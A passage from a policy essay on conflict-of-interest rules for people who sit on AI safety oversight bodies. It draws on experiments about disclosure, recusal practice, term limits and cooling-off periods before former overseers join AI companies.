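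Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the person they advised didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when that person did. People who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made worse estimates and earned less than people who didn't know.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the other person to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. The same could happen on a safety committee when a member declares a friendship with the chief executive. The member might feel that declaring it had dealt with the problem, while the others discounted the member's views only slightly.

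Jacob Rose and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of friendship directly in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* They asked experienced company directors how much they would cut an imaginary company's research budget. A large enough cut would raise profits and earn the chief executive a bonus, but harm the company in the long run.

| The director's situation | Share who cut enough to secure the bonus |
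|---|---|
| Not a friend of the chief executive | 6% |
| A friend, but shareholders didn't know | 46% |
| A friend, and shareholders knew | 62% |

The effect of friendship was very large. The extra effect of disclosure is less certain, because only a few dozen directors took part and the difference between 46% and 62% is only a handful of people. The friendship was also imaginary. Still, the result does not support the idea that disclosure makes a director more careful.

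Disclosure works better when people can still remove the conflict. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. This is a strong reason to ask about ties before an appointment, when the candidate can still sell shares, give up a job or withdraw.

Publishing personal relationships also reduces privacy. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing relationships in its public accounts of grants and removed most of the earlier disclosures. It felt that some had unnecessarily infringed the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Staff still have to disclose relationships to the people who approve grants, but outsiders who don't know about a relationship can't check how those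 people handle it.

An appointing authority could publish candidates' jobs, grants and shareholdings, and ask them to report friendships confidentially to an independent checker. The checker would decide whether a friendship required recusal, and the authority would publish the recusal without explaining the friendship. Other members could then follow a rule instead of guessing how much to discount a colleague's opinion.

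### Checks after appointment

Even a careful check goes out of date, because people make friends, change jobs and buy shares. Members should update their lists of ties every year and whenever something important changes. The checker could also pick one member at random each year and check that member's list again from scratch. This would make it riskier for members to leave something out, and the checker wouldn't have to investigate everyone.

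Long service creates ties to the people being overseen. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a possible sign that a director is no longer independent. A single term of four to six years would probably be better for a safety seat, because AI companies change so quickly. Under Anthropic's renewable one-year terms, a trustee who wants to stay has to keep the other trustees happy every year. The term limit should be set before anyone takes the seat. Otherwise, the company could introduce one later to remove a critic, as some people suspected Ben & Jerry's new owner of doing.

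A body should also publish its recusals. For each one, it could give the date, the general subject, who stood aside and who made the decision instead. It could wait six months if an earlier notice would reveal an unreleased model. Outsiders could then see if, for example, a member had missed twelve of the year's thirty main decisions and should perhaps give up the seat.

Rules on later employment matter because AI companies recruit heavily from government. Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI plan, went to OpenAI to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of a British research funding agency in September 2026 and joined Anthropic, according to Financial News.

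US law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government about specific cases they handled, but usually lets them take a job with a company involved in those cases. Officials who are discussing a job with a company must stay out of government matters that affect its finances. Safety bodies should copy that rule and start recusal at the first serious conversation about a job. A trustee in Tino Cuéllar's position would then have to step aside before accepting an offer from Anthropic, and the date of the recusal would show when talks began.

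After leaving the seat, a person should wait two years before working for any company they oversaw. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so it would be safer for the company to adopt a public policy of not hiring its former overseers during that time. The body could also pay them part of their salary while they wait. It should fix the amount and set the money aside when they are appointed, so the company can't reward a lenient overseer with a generous payment at the end.
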